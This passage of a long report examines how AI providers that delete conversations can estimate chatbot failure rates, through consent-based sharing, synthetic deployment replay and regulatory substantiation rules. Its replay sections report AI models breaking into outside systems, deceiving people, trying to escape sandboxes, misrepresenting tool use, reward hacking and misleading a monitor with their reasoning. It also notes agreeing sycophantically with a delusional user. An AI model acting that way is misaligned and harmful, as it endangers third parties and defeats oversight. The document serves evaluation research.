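With r = 2%, p = 0.015% and k = 10, this gives about 0.15%. The service could then have had nearly 1,500 failures in the month, compared with 150 if the sharers' bound applied to everyone.

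Differences of that size do occur between collections of conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of running the same content filter over several of them. The filter flagged 0.28% of the chatbot's replies in ShareGPT, where people chose individual conversations to share. It flagged 5.18%, about 18 times the rate, in WildChat, where people agreed beforehand to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The two collections also had different users, and most of the flagged messages from WildChat users were sexual, so this ratio can't be used as k for wrong doses. But it suggests that ten is a reasonable value to test.

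### Who agrees

The highest agreement rate, 91.7% of 205 participants, comes from an experiment in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026). Swiss residents asked a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives and then decided whether to donate the anonymised conversation to train an open-source model. They had already volunteered for a study, and the project was non-commercial.

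People are more reluctant to share their private chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users (27%) donated their histories. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 237 of 1,131 surveyed users (21%) of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, shared their chats.

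Unsolicited emails can get very few responses. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) reports that only 0.7% of 15,270 people who had barely used a mental-health chatbot completed an emailed survey, even though reminders offered a $10 gift card. The survey didn't ask for their conversations, which people might be less willing to share.

The next table applies the formula to these agreement rates. In each row, reviewers have read 20,000 shared conversations and found no failures.

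| Share who agree | Bound if refusers' conversations fail equally often | Bound if they fail ten times as often | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 98% |
| 21% (Character.AI users) | 0.015% | 0.12% | 79% |
| 27% (ChatGPT users) | 0.015% | 0.11% | 73% |
| 92% (Swiss ballot chatbot) | 0.015% | 0.03% | 8% |

If users share 27% of conversations instead of 2%, most conversations still go unseen, so the limit on how often the AI could have misbehaved barely improves. In the worst case, it misbehaved in every conversation that wasn't shared. To bring that worst-case rate below one in 10,000, users would have to share more than 99.99% of conversations.

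The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues found that donors had lower well-being than people who refused, told chatbots more about themselves and were more often single. A review of these chats might therefore overstate how often companion chatbots talk with people in trouble. (The results for heavy users are inconsistent: they donated less often according to the regression table, but more often according to the accompanying text.) By contrast, *ShareChat* (2025), a collection built from public links, warns that people probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that WildChat may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

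Microsoft could check WildChat against a random sample because it had its own users' conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that WildChat users resembled the most active users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. Over the period studied, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. Some of the difference between the two must come from Copilot being part of a search engine. Still, a failure rate measured on WildChat would reflect an unusual mix of tasks.

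A few people's choices about whether to donate can also greatly change the estimate. Sehgal and colleagues looked for people using ChatGPT to help answer paid research studies, and found it in 1% of 712,930 submissions by 408 people. Of those people, 21 accounted for 64% of the cases. If those 21 had refused to donate, the estimate would have been 0.4%. A chatbot's failures could be just as concentrated, for instance among users with long, delusional conversations.

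To check for bias, the same researchers compared the 425 earlier donors who also shared their records of paid studies and the 342 who didn't. The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often and had similar demographics. This is mildly reassuring, but everyone compared had already donated their chats once, so the comparison reveals little about the 73% who never did.

### Asking someone in distress

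Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. A person in that state may agree to share the conversation only to get back to it, or because she thinks the help depends on agreeing. The service could wait a day before asking and keep the text on her device until then. But if she shares her phone with a violent partner, a message the next morning asking about the chat could put her in danger.

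Software can't reliably identify the users it shouldn't ask to share a conversation. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied 766 people who donated their chat histories, of whom 195 had at least moderate symptoms of depression. The best model based on their language identified only about half of those 195, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged had symptoms below that level. The model used whole histories, whereas a service that keeps no records would have only one conversation.

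Even a calm user may not know what she is agreeing to. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that users typically can't assess who may read their chats, and that warning labels are not enough when the product keeps inviting people to confide. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) recounts how people could find ChatGPT conversations through Google's search engine after users had inadvertently shared them. Some contained passport numbers and medical records.

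A good request would therefore name the readers, the purpose and the date of deletion. These details also affect who agrees. In their scenario study *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026) found that explicit consent and anonymisation made people more willing to share, while longer storage and wider access made them less willing. When Wildemann and Ambach gave some participants detailed controls, those participants were as likely to donate as the others, but they used the controls to restrict what researchers could do with the data.

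Narrow consent makes donated chats less useful for case C, the failure nobody had thought to look for. Sehgal and colleagues could study cheating in research only because they reused chat histories from an unrelated project. Their new consent form mentioned a possible link to "prior research records" but did not name the chat histories. Their university's ethics board approved this, though some donors might have been surprised.

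### Other people in the chat, and children

A user who agrees to share a conversation can't consent on behalf of the other people she described in it, such as a sister whose diagnosis she mentioned. Details about other people are common in the conversations that matter most. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

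A program can remove names before researchers receive the conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used one that ran on each participant's computer and removed names and email addresses before the upload. This doesn't protect the sister if the story itself identifies her. Removing names would also ruin an investigation of the biased bank assistant in case B, unless the program replaced each name with a label such as "foreign-sounding".

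The Character.AI and ChatGPT donation studies recruited only adults, so they provide little evidence about children. Researchers who study children normally ask a parent for permission, but the parent may want to read the chat first. That could put a teenager who has asked about abuse at home in danger. A service that excludes everyone under 18 avoids this risk but gets no shared conversations from some of its most vulnerable users.

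### Before or after the conversation

People who know in advance that someone might read a conversation may leave out embarrassing details or avoid the subject altogether. If they are asked to share it only afterwards, they have already spoken freely, but they know exactly what they would be revealing and can refuse, so asking then mainly affects which conversations get shared.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT histories that 300 people were paid to donate with the chats of 300 heavy WildChat users. The donors had built up their histories before anyone asked for them, while the WildChat users had agreed beforehand to share theirs. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges and the WildChat ones 2.6. The researchers suggest that knowing about the recording may have made WildChat users more guarded, but WildChat was also a free outside website rather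 than people's usual ChatGPT account, which could explain the whole difference. A service could test whether knowing matters by telling a random half of its users about the recording in advance.

The advantage of asking afterwards would probably fade if a service asked often, since regular users would come to expect it.

Letting people edit the text before they send it may persuade more of them to agree. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested AI-assisted editing with 188 people whom a chatbot had interviewed on a sensitive topic. The editing reduced the personal information they revealed without making the data worse. Edits are riskier when the text is used to check a model's behaviour. If the parent in case A removed the toddler's age and weight, a pharmacist couldn't tell whether the dose was wrong, and the edited text would no longer match a signed receipt.

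### Getting a better sample

The simplest improvement is to have software choose at random which users to ask, and to publish how many it asked and how many refused. Without those figures, nobody can work out r. Random selection prevents the company from asking only its happiest users, but unhappy users can still refuse.

Payment can persuade some users to share their conversations. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a conversation history and a few dollars more for other files and a survey. Money will appeal most to people who need it, and it may tempt some to invent a conversation or provoke a bad answer. A signed receipt would expose an invented conversation but would not show that a user had provoked a bad answer.

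Varying the payment at random can show how reluctant users differ. Suppose 10% of people share for $1, and their conversations have a failure rate of 0.1%. Among another randomly chosen group, 40% share for $10, and the rate is 0.25%. If everyone who would share for $1 would also share for $10, the extra 30% must have a failure rate of 0.3%, three times that of the eager sharers:

(0.40 × 0.25% − 0.10 × 0.1%) / 0.30 = 0.3%

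This is real evidence about k, though not for the 60% who refused even $10.

Weighting corrects for differences between shared conversations and the rest that the service can measure. Suppose late-night chats make up 10% of all conversations but only 400 of the 20,000 shared ones. Reviewers find four failures among those 400 and 20 among the other 19,600. The raw failure rate is 0.12%. Giving late-night chats a 10% weight raises it to 0.19%. Zhang and colleagues used a related correction based on age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the platform. But weighting can't correct for something nobody recorded, such as shame, and if reviewers have found no failures, the weighted rate is still zero.

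A classifier could instead check each conversation in memory and ask the user to share it only if something looks wrong. In the earlier example of a million conversations with ten real failures, suppose the classifier flags nine of the failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. If 20% of the flagged users agree to share, reviewers will get about 200 conversations containing roughly two failures. By comparison, if the 2% of users who share without being flagged were typical, their 20,000 conversations would contain an average of 0.2 failures. Asking only about flagged conversations would therefore find about nine times as many failures, and reviewers would read about a hundredth as many conversations.

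The classifier still misses problems it wasn't trained to flag, and it will tend to select people at bad moments. About 1,000 users with harmless conversations would also get a message hinting that something had gone wrong. The service could send the same request to some users at random, which would make the hint less alarming and give reviewers a few conversations that the classifier had passed.

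## Synthetic replay: testing the model on conversations like the real ones

A provider that has deleted its conversations can still test the deployed model with synthetic replay, which means running the model on artificial or reconstructed conversations meant to resemble real use. Purely artificial conversations contain no customer secrets, so staff can read all of them without asking for consent.

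Ordinary benchmarks also use artificial prompts, but their designers usually pick prompts that are difficult or easy to score, so a model that fails 3% of a benchmark may fail customers far more or far less often. A zero-retention provider can't re-run real conversations because it has no saved transcripts. Outsiders can test the live product without the provider's help by posing as users, as Dragos did when it planted fake secrets in prompts, but they have to guess what other users ask.

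### From a description of the traffic to a failure rate

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose. While each conversation is in memory, software updates counts of conversations by features such as topic, language and number of messages. The hospital then deletes the text. A second model uses the counts to write 30,000 similar conversations, and the hospital sends them through the same system its patients use, with the same instructions, documents and filters. Pharmacists, or a grading model they have checked, mark the answers.

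Most patients ask about things like appointments, so the hospital writes extra conversations about medicines and corrects for this afterwards.

| Topic | Share of real conversations | Test conversations | Wrong doses found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's medicines | 2% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Adults' medicines | 18% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 80% | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

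The raw failure rate is 60 in 30,000, or 0.2%. Weighting each topic by its share of real conversations gives 0.028%, about a seventh of the raw rate. The last row has zero failures, but by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 0.03%, which would nearly double the overall estimate.

The hospital can apply the 0.028% estimate to its patients only if the artificial conversations resemble the real ones, the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with patients, the graders recognise wrong doses, and the tested system is the one patients use. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate could be badly wrong no matter how many test conversations the hospital runs.

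For the biased bank assistant in case B, a replay may work better than real transcripts. The bank can send the same question twice and change only the customer's name. Real customers with different names also tend to ask different questions, which makes it harder to tell whether the name caused the worse advice.

### How well OpenAI's forecasts did

OpenAI has tested a method closely related to synthetic replay by comparing its results with how models later behaved in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They cut off conversations with an older model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After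 the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them. OpenAI's older test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got seven right, about the same as guessing. OpenAI says such tests are weak partly because prompts that caused trouble before may not represent the full range of what people ask.

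Exact rates were harder to predict. Across 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a guess that rates would not change only 11 times. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

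To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect copy of the live system would have produced the same rates, but their test setup did not. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect it arose because their software differed from the software that served customers, a difference they have since fixed. So even a company testing its own model on its own users' messages can fail to reproduce its deployed system.

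A provider that keeps no conversation records can't copy this method directly, because the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers and temporary chats.

### Starting without saved conversations

Public conversations are one substitute. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time using WildChat.

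Replaying WildChat conversations gives useful estimates of real failure rates, even though the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applied the method to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The most common failures it measured were ten thousand times as common as the rarest, so predictions this accurate can still distinguish rare failures from common ones. WildChat also exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close to its real rate, although nobody had chosen the conversations to test for it. This is encouraging for case C, the failure nobody thought to look for.

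The method's errors were about 37 times as large for failures that arise mostly when a model works as an agent, such as misrepresenting what work it has finished, as for other failures. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. These conversations probably resemble those of a bank's coding agent even less than they resemble ChatGPT's. The bank also could not measure how far off its estimate was, because Sheahan and Carroll needed OpenAI's private records to measure that for theirs.

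A provider could instead train a conversation-writing model on its customers' conversations, using differential privacy, and then delete the originals. The model's conversations should match those customers' usual topics and phrasing better than WildChat does. But differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can influence the model, so it could reproduce thousands of ordinary questions about painkillers and still omit the one strangely worded question that led the deployed AI to recommend a tenfold overdose.

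Any description of the traffic also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation, but the researchers concluded they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files and websites as well as on what the user types. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools by generating the result of each command. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

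A judging model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A zero-retention provider lacks most of these resources. Its customers often keep their own code and system logs, so a customer such as a bank may be able to build a much more realistic replay than the provider can.

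### Whether the model notices

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning of the GPT-5.2 that took part in the conversations for explicit statements that someone was evaluating it and for "metagaming", or reasoning about the process that oversees it.

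| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions. Most false alarms in real use seem to have come from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

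Deployment simulation looked like real use because real people had written the messages, an advantage artificial conversations lack. Real patients misspell drug names, leave out their child's weight and change the subject, while a model asked to imitate them may write unrealistically tidy messages. A provider can check for this by running the same classifier on its artificial conversations, but it needs some real ones for comparison, perhaps from users who agreed to share them.

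### Re-creating Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic faced this problem when it recreated the circumstances of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. It had found the incidents by searching old test records, so it knew what had gone wrong and could include the features that seemed to matter. In the main scenario, an automated auditor gives the model a security exercise that has no permitted solution and runs on an imitation of the internet. In a second scenario, the model gets ordinary programming and data work that it can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay inside.

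| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. With 150 runs of the security exercise per model, chance could easily explain the difference between 31% and 33%, but not the gap between either and 82%. The replay therefore reproduced the fault and showed that it occurred less often in the newer models.

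The 31% and 33% are much harder to interpret, because in every harmful run the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually took the whole environment for a simulation, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. That conclusion was correct here, but Mythos 5 had wrongly reached it in the original incident.

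Perhaps the newer models would have stopped if the systems had been real, and the test exaggerates the danger. Anthropic admits that its auditor's messages may have read as if a model had written them, which would justify the models' suspicion. But the models may also convince themselves that they are in a simulation whenever a task is impossible, and then they could behave the same way on real systems. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because its environment was always a simulation.

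Here, the models seem to have behaved worse when they recognised a test, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about. A replay could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model behaves in real use, so nobody can correct the estimate by simply assuming that real behaviour is a bit worse.

The 82% also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 fails in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers' tasks create similar conditions. Assuming Mythos 5 behaved as it did in the test, there would be 82 harmful runs per million tasks if one task in 10,000 created those conditions, and fewer than one if one task in a million did.

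Anthropic built these scenarios after the incidents to fill a gap in its pre-release tests, which had not detected the problem. The company now runs the scenarios before each release and expects that other gaps remain. Without records of the incidents, a provider would have found it much harder to know what to recreate.

Anthropic also re-created a simplified version of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. None of the eight released Claude models it tested attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Including a model with a known fault is a useful precaution, because if every model behaves well, the replay may be too easy.

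The company also tried a quicker method, which was to place newer models in the saved transcripts just before a harmful step and let them take one turn. Opus 5 declined to continue every time in Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never in an internal research model's. Anthropic warns that this is weak evidence of how a model would behave on its own, because each model started partway through another model's work.

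### Errors in the grading

Williams and colleagues used the same grading model before and after release, so their comparison can't expose failures that the model missed both times. If it overlooked every wrong dose, the predicted and observed rates would both be zero, and the forecast would look perfect.

Letting the grader read the model's reasoning can make its judgments better or worse. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor was misled by Mythos 5's written reasoning and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, compared with about 50% when it couldn't see that reasoning. By contrast, Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning made their estimates of misaligned behaviour slightly worse, raising the average error from 3.6-fold to 4-fold. The estimates worsened most for concealed uncertainty, because a model's doubts may appear only in its reasoning.

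It therefore seems sensible to grade each conversation both ways and have a person read those where the two grades differ. Human review is easy in a synthetic replay because there is no confidentiality to protect.

### Testing the product that people use

A dispute in autumn 2026 over voting information shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a test used the right system. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study by Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers asked seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common election questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This gave them realistic wording without using anyone's private conversations.

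In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate facts, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave outdated or inaccurate facts in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The 13.9% would match the average voter's experience only if voters split their questions among the services as the researchers did.

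Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. If so, the objection doesn't explain much of Claude's error rate, though a published comparison of the same questions on both versions would be better evidence than either side's statement.

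Meta had made a similar complaint about an earlier test, which Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described in 2024. Expert testers rated about half of the answers from several models as inaccurate, and one of Meta's models claimed that Californians could vote by text message. Meta dismissed the results because the testers had used developer interfaces, while the public would normally use a different product.

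Such objections are sometimes right, because a chatbot includes more than a model. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 questions about the midterms, the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Through a connection without the search tool, the same models would have to answer from memory and could easily give last year's deadline. Chatbots also adapt to their users. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which the same prompt got different answers in real people's ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than through a bare connection to the model.

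Testers can't necessarily measure this difference once and correct for it later. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers from ChatGPT and the developer interface and found that the largest consistent differences were in readability, formatting and attempts to keep the user engaged. Several differences reversed direction when the model changed from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that companies often update their systems without announcing it, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use. Attestation could tie a result to the exact model in service, but most services don't offer it.

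For a business with a zero-retention agreement, the developer interface is normally the right one to test. But the hospital adds its own instructions, documents and filters. If its chatbot gives wrong doses because someone uploaded an old dosage table, the provider won't find the error by replaying conversations on the model alone. The hospital has to run the replay itself or give the provider a copy of the whole system.

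### Tendencies and particular events

Replay is most useful for faults that recur, because developers can change one thing at a time and see what makes a difference. Anthropic did this with saved transcripts from Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company it mistook for part of an exercise. In re-runs, the model engaged with the company's website about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate, but a notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and a direct instruction to stay away cut it to zero. Developers could run the same experiment on an artificial conversation, as long as it triggers the fault.

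Comparisons between versions can also remain accurate despite some errors that would make an absolute estimate wrong. If a grader misses half of all wrong doses and finds 40 from the old version and 10 from the new one, the new version still gave about a quarter as many wrong doses. The comparison becomes unreliable if the error affects the versions differently. Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, so a difference in how convincing they found the test may explain part of its better score.

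Synthetic replay is still unlikely to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest testing more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then weighting the results to correct for this, but that requires knowing which conversations those are.

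Even a replay that meets every assumption can't show that a particular failure never happened. If the hospital runs 30,000 representative conversations and finds no wrong doses, it can rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, but the model could still have given 100 wrong doses in a million real conversations.

The case of Anthropic's internal research model shows how misleading a replay can be about a single event. The model originally stopped its attack after identifying the target as a real company. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the re-runs. Anyone with only the re-runs would have concluded that the model almost certainly continued the attack.

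## How regulators have treated safety claims that cannot be checked

Under US consumer law, a company that has deleted its customers' conversations can still advertise that its AI is safe, but it must have evidence for the claim before making it. If it has none, a regulator can act without proving the claim wrong.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, requires a business to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about its product, including an implied one. It calls this requirement substantiation. In a policy statement appended to its decision against Thompson Medical, the FTC (1984) explained that people assume a company has grounds for such a claim and would be less likely to rely on it if they knew otherwise.

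A company that advertises "tests prove" must have those tests. If the advertisement mentions no specific evidence, the FTC decides how much the company needs by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. For a hospital chatbot that recommends children's doses, the possible harm would count heavily. The hospital could argue that keeping transcripts would intrude too much on privacy, but it would still need other support for its claim.

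A company can break the rule with a true claim if it had no basis for the claim at the time. The hospital would break the rule by advertising a guess that its chatbot gives a wrong dose in fewer than one answer in 10,000, even if it later found that the guess was correct. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to impose, but the company can't use new tests to make up for the evidence it lacked when it made the claim.

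If the FTC alleges that a claim is false, the company can defend itself with evidence gathered at any time. A provider without transcripts could therefore run a synthetic replay after a complaint to help show that its claim was true, but the replay would not make up for evidence the provider lacked when it advertised.

The rule requires support only for objective claims, such as "our filter catches 99% of dangerous answers." A general statement such as "we care about safety" probably needs no support. A provider that offers zero data retention (ZDR) can avoid much of the problem by keeping its advertising vague.

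### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is output that is incorrect or misleading. Texas's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it may have broken the state's consumer law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

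Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that by then the software was in use at four or more major Texas hospitals, and that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries across all its customers. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, that would be 54 severe errors. Under the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support the claim. This would take one person about five years at two minutes per summary, which is an optimistic estimate for comparing a summary with a patient's record.

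The two sides filed a settlement in court in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). Pieces must either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Disclosure would help a hospital understand how Pieces defines "severe", but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the rate is right.

The agreement lasts five years, although Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately, so the true rate remains in dispute despite the settlement.

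### Claims that outsiders could test

In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, a company that sells facial recognition software for home security systems. The complaint alleged that the company had made both false and unsupported claims.

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| It trained the software on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people and made variants of them |
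| The software has zero gender or racial bias | It had no evidence for this |
| A photo or video can't fool the software | Its evidence was inadequate |
| Its accuracy is among the highest on the market | The claim was false or misleading, and unsupported |

The FTC could use the way IntelliVision had built the product to show that the first claim was false. For the second claim, it only needed to show that the company had no evidence to support it. Results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that tests face recognition, also undermined IntelliVision's claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

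No test could have fully supported "zero bias" anyway. Even if the software made mistakes on exactly 1% of the faces in each of two groups of 10,000, the true error rates could still differ by almost 0.3 percentage points, with the matching results due to chance. A bank whose assistant showed no bias in a similar test could honestly advertise that result, but could not honestly claim that the assistant treats everyone equally.

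The FTC's final order prohibits IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable testing. In related advice to businesses, *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), the agency warns, "Testing after the fact isn't enough."

The FTC took a similar approach to Workado, which advertised that its software was 98% accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. In its April 2025 complaint, the FTC cited independent tests that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance. It alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. A provider that supports a claim about its chatbot with synthetic replay could make the same mistake if its test conversations don't resemble the ones its customers have.

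The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the software's effectiveness when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. Workado must also email customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years. Neither of the FTC's announcements mentions a fine for the original claim, but each violation of the final order could cost Workado up to $53,088.

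Testers could check these two products without anyone's private records by supplying faces or texts for which they already knew the right answer. This also works for some chatbot claims, such as accuracy on a fixed set of medical questions, but it can't show how often real patients got wrong doses last month. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), said that standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing and would probably require information about testing and training.

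### Promises about privacy

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise is an objective claim. The closest FTC precedent is its 2020 complaint against Zoom, which advertised end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the people in a meeting can read its content. The FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access to meetings, and that it had misled users about this since at least 2016. The FTC also alleged that Zoom kept some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days, though it told users that it encrypted them as soon as the meeting ended.

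Ordinary users couldn't have discovered who held the encryption keys by using Zoom, because a meeting looks the same either way. The FTC's allegation required only that the system worked differently from how Zoom had advertised it, not that Zoom's staff had listened to anyone.

The FTC (2021) approved the final order by three votes to two, and the two dissenting commissioners thought it too weak. The order requires Zoom to maintain a security programme and have it independently assessed every two years. The assessments continue for 20 years, and Zoom paid no monetary relief, according to Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC’s Data Security Charges* (2020). The independent assessor is the part of the remedy that is useful for ZDR, because an assessor can inspect keys, software and deletion controls without viewing customers' meetings.

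Texas brought a similar case against Meta in May 2026 over WhatsApp's promise, quoted in the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff’s Original Petition* (2026), that "not even WhatsApp can see" users' messages. The state alleges that Meta has access to "virtually all" private communications on the app, as Reuters' *Texas sues Meta, WhatsApp over encryption privacy claims* (2026) reported, and Meta denies it. Daily Security Review's *Texas AG Sues Meta Over WhatsApp Encryption Claims* (2026) describes the alleged method as an internal system through which employees and contractors can request messages. If the case goes to trial, Texas will have to show what Meta's software and staff can do, and old messages might reveal little about that.

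No US authority appears to have brought a case over an AI provider's zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise. Dragos's 2026 experiment, which detected several services mishandling text sent with a no-retention setting, shows how someone might gather evidence for such a case.

### The chatbot lawsuits of 2026

The states suing OpenAI over chatbot safety accuse it of making false assurances. Florida filed the first of these suits on 1 June 2026. Its complaint cites advertisements telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and changes to the product.

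Part of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew before it made its claims. Florida alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation for its GPT-4o model to about a week so it could launch a day before a Google announcement. Test plans, results and staff emails could confirm or refute such an allegation without records of customers' conversations.

Florida also relies heavily on saved conversations. State prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint cites a former OpenAI researcher who analyzed another user's logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with the user in 86% of exchanges while encouraging his invented mathematical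 theories. Without these logs, Florida could still have tested how ChatGPT responds to similar users, but it would have had much less evidence of what ChatGPT told these two people.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

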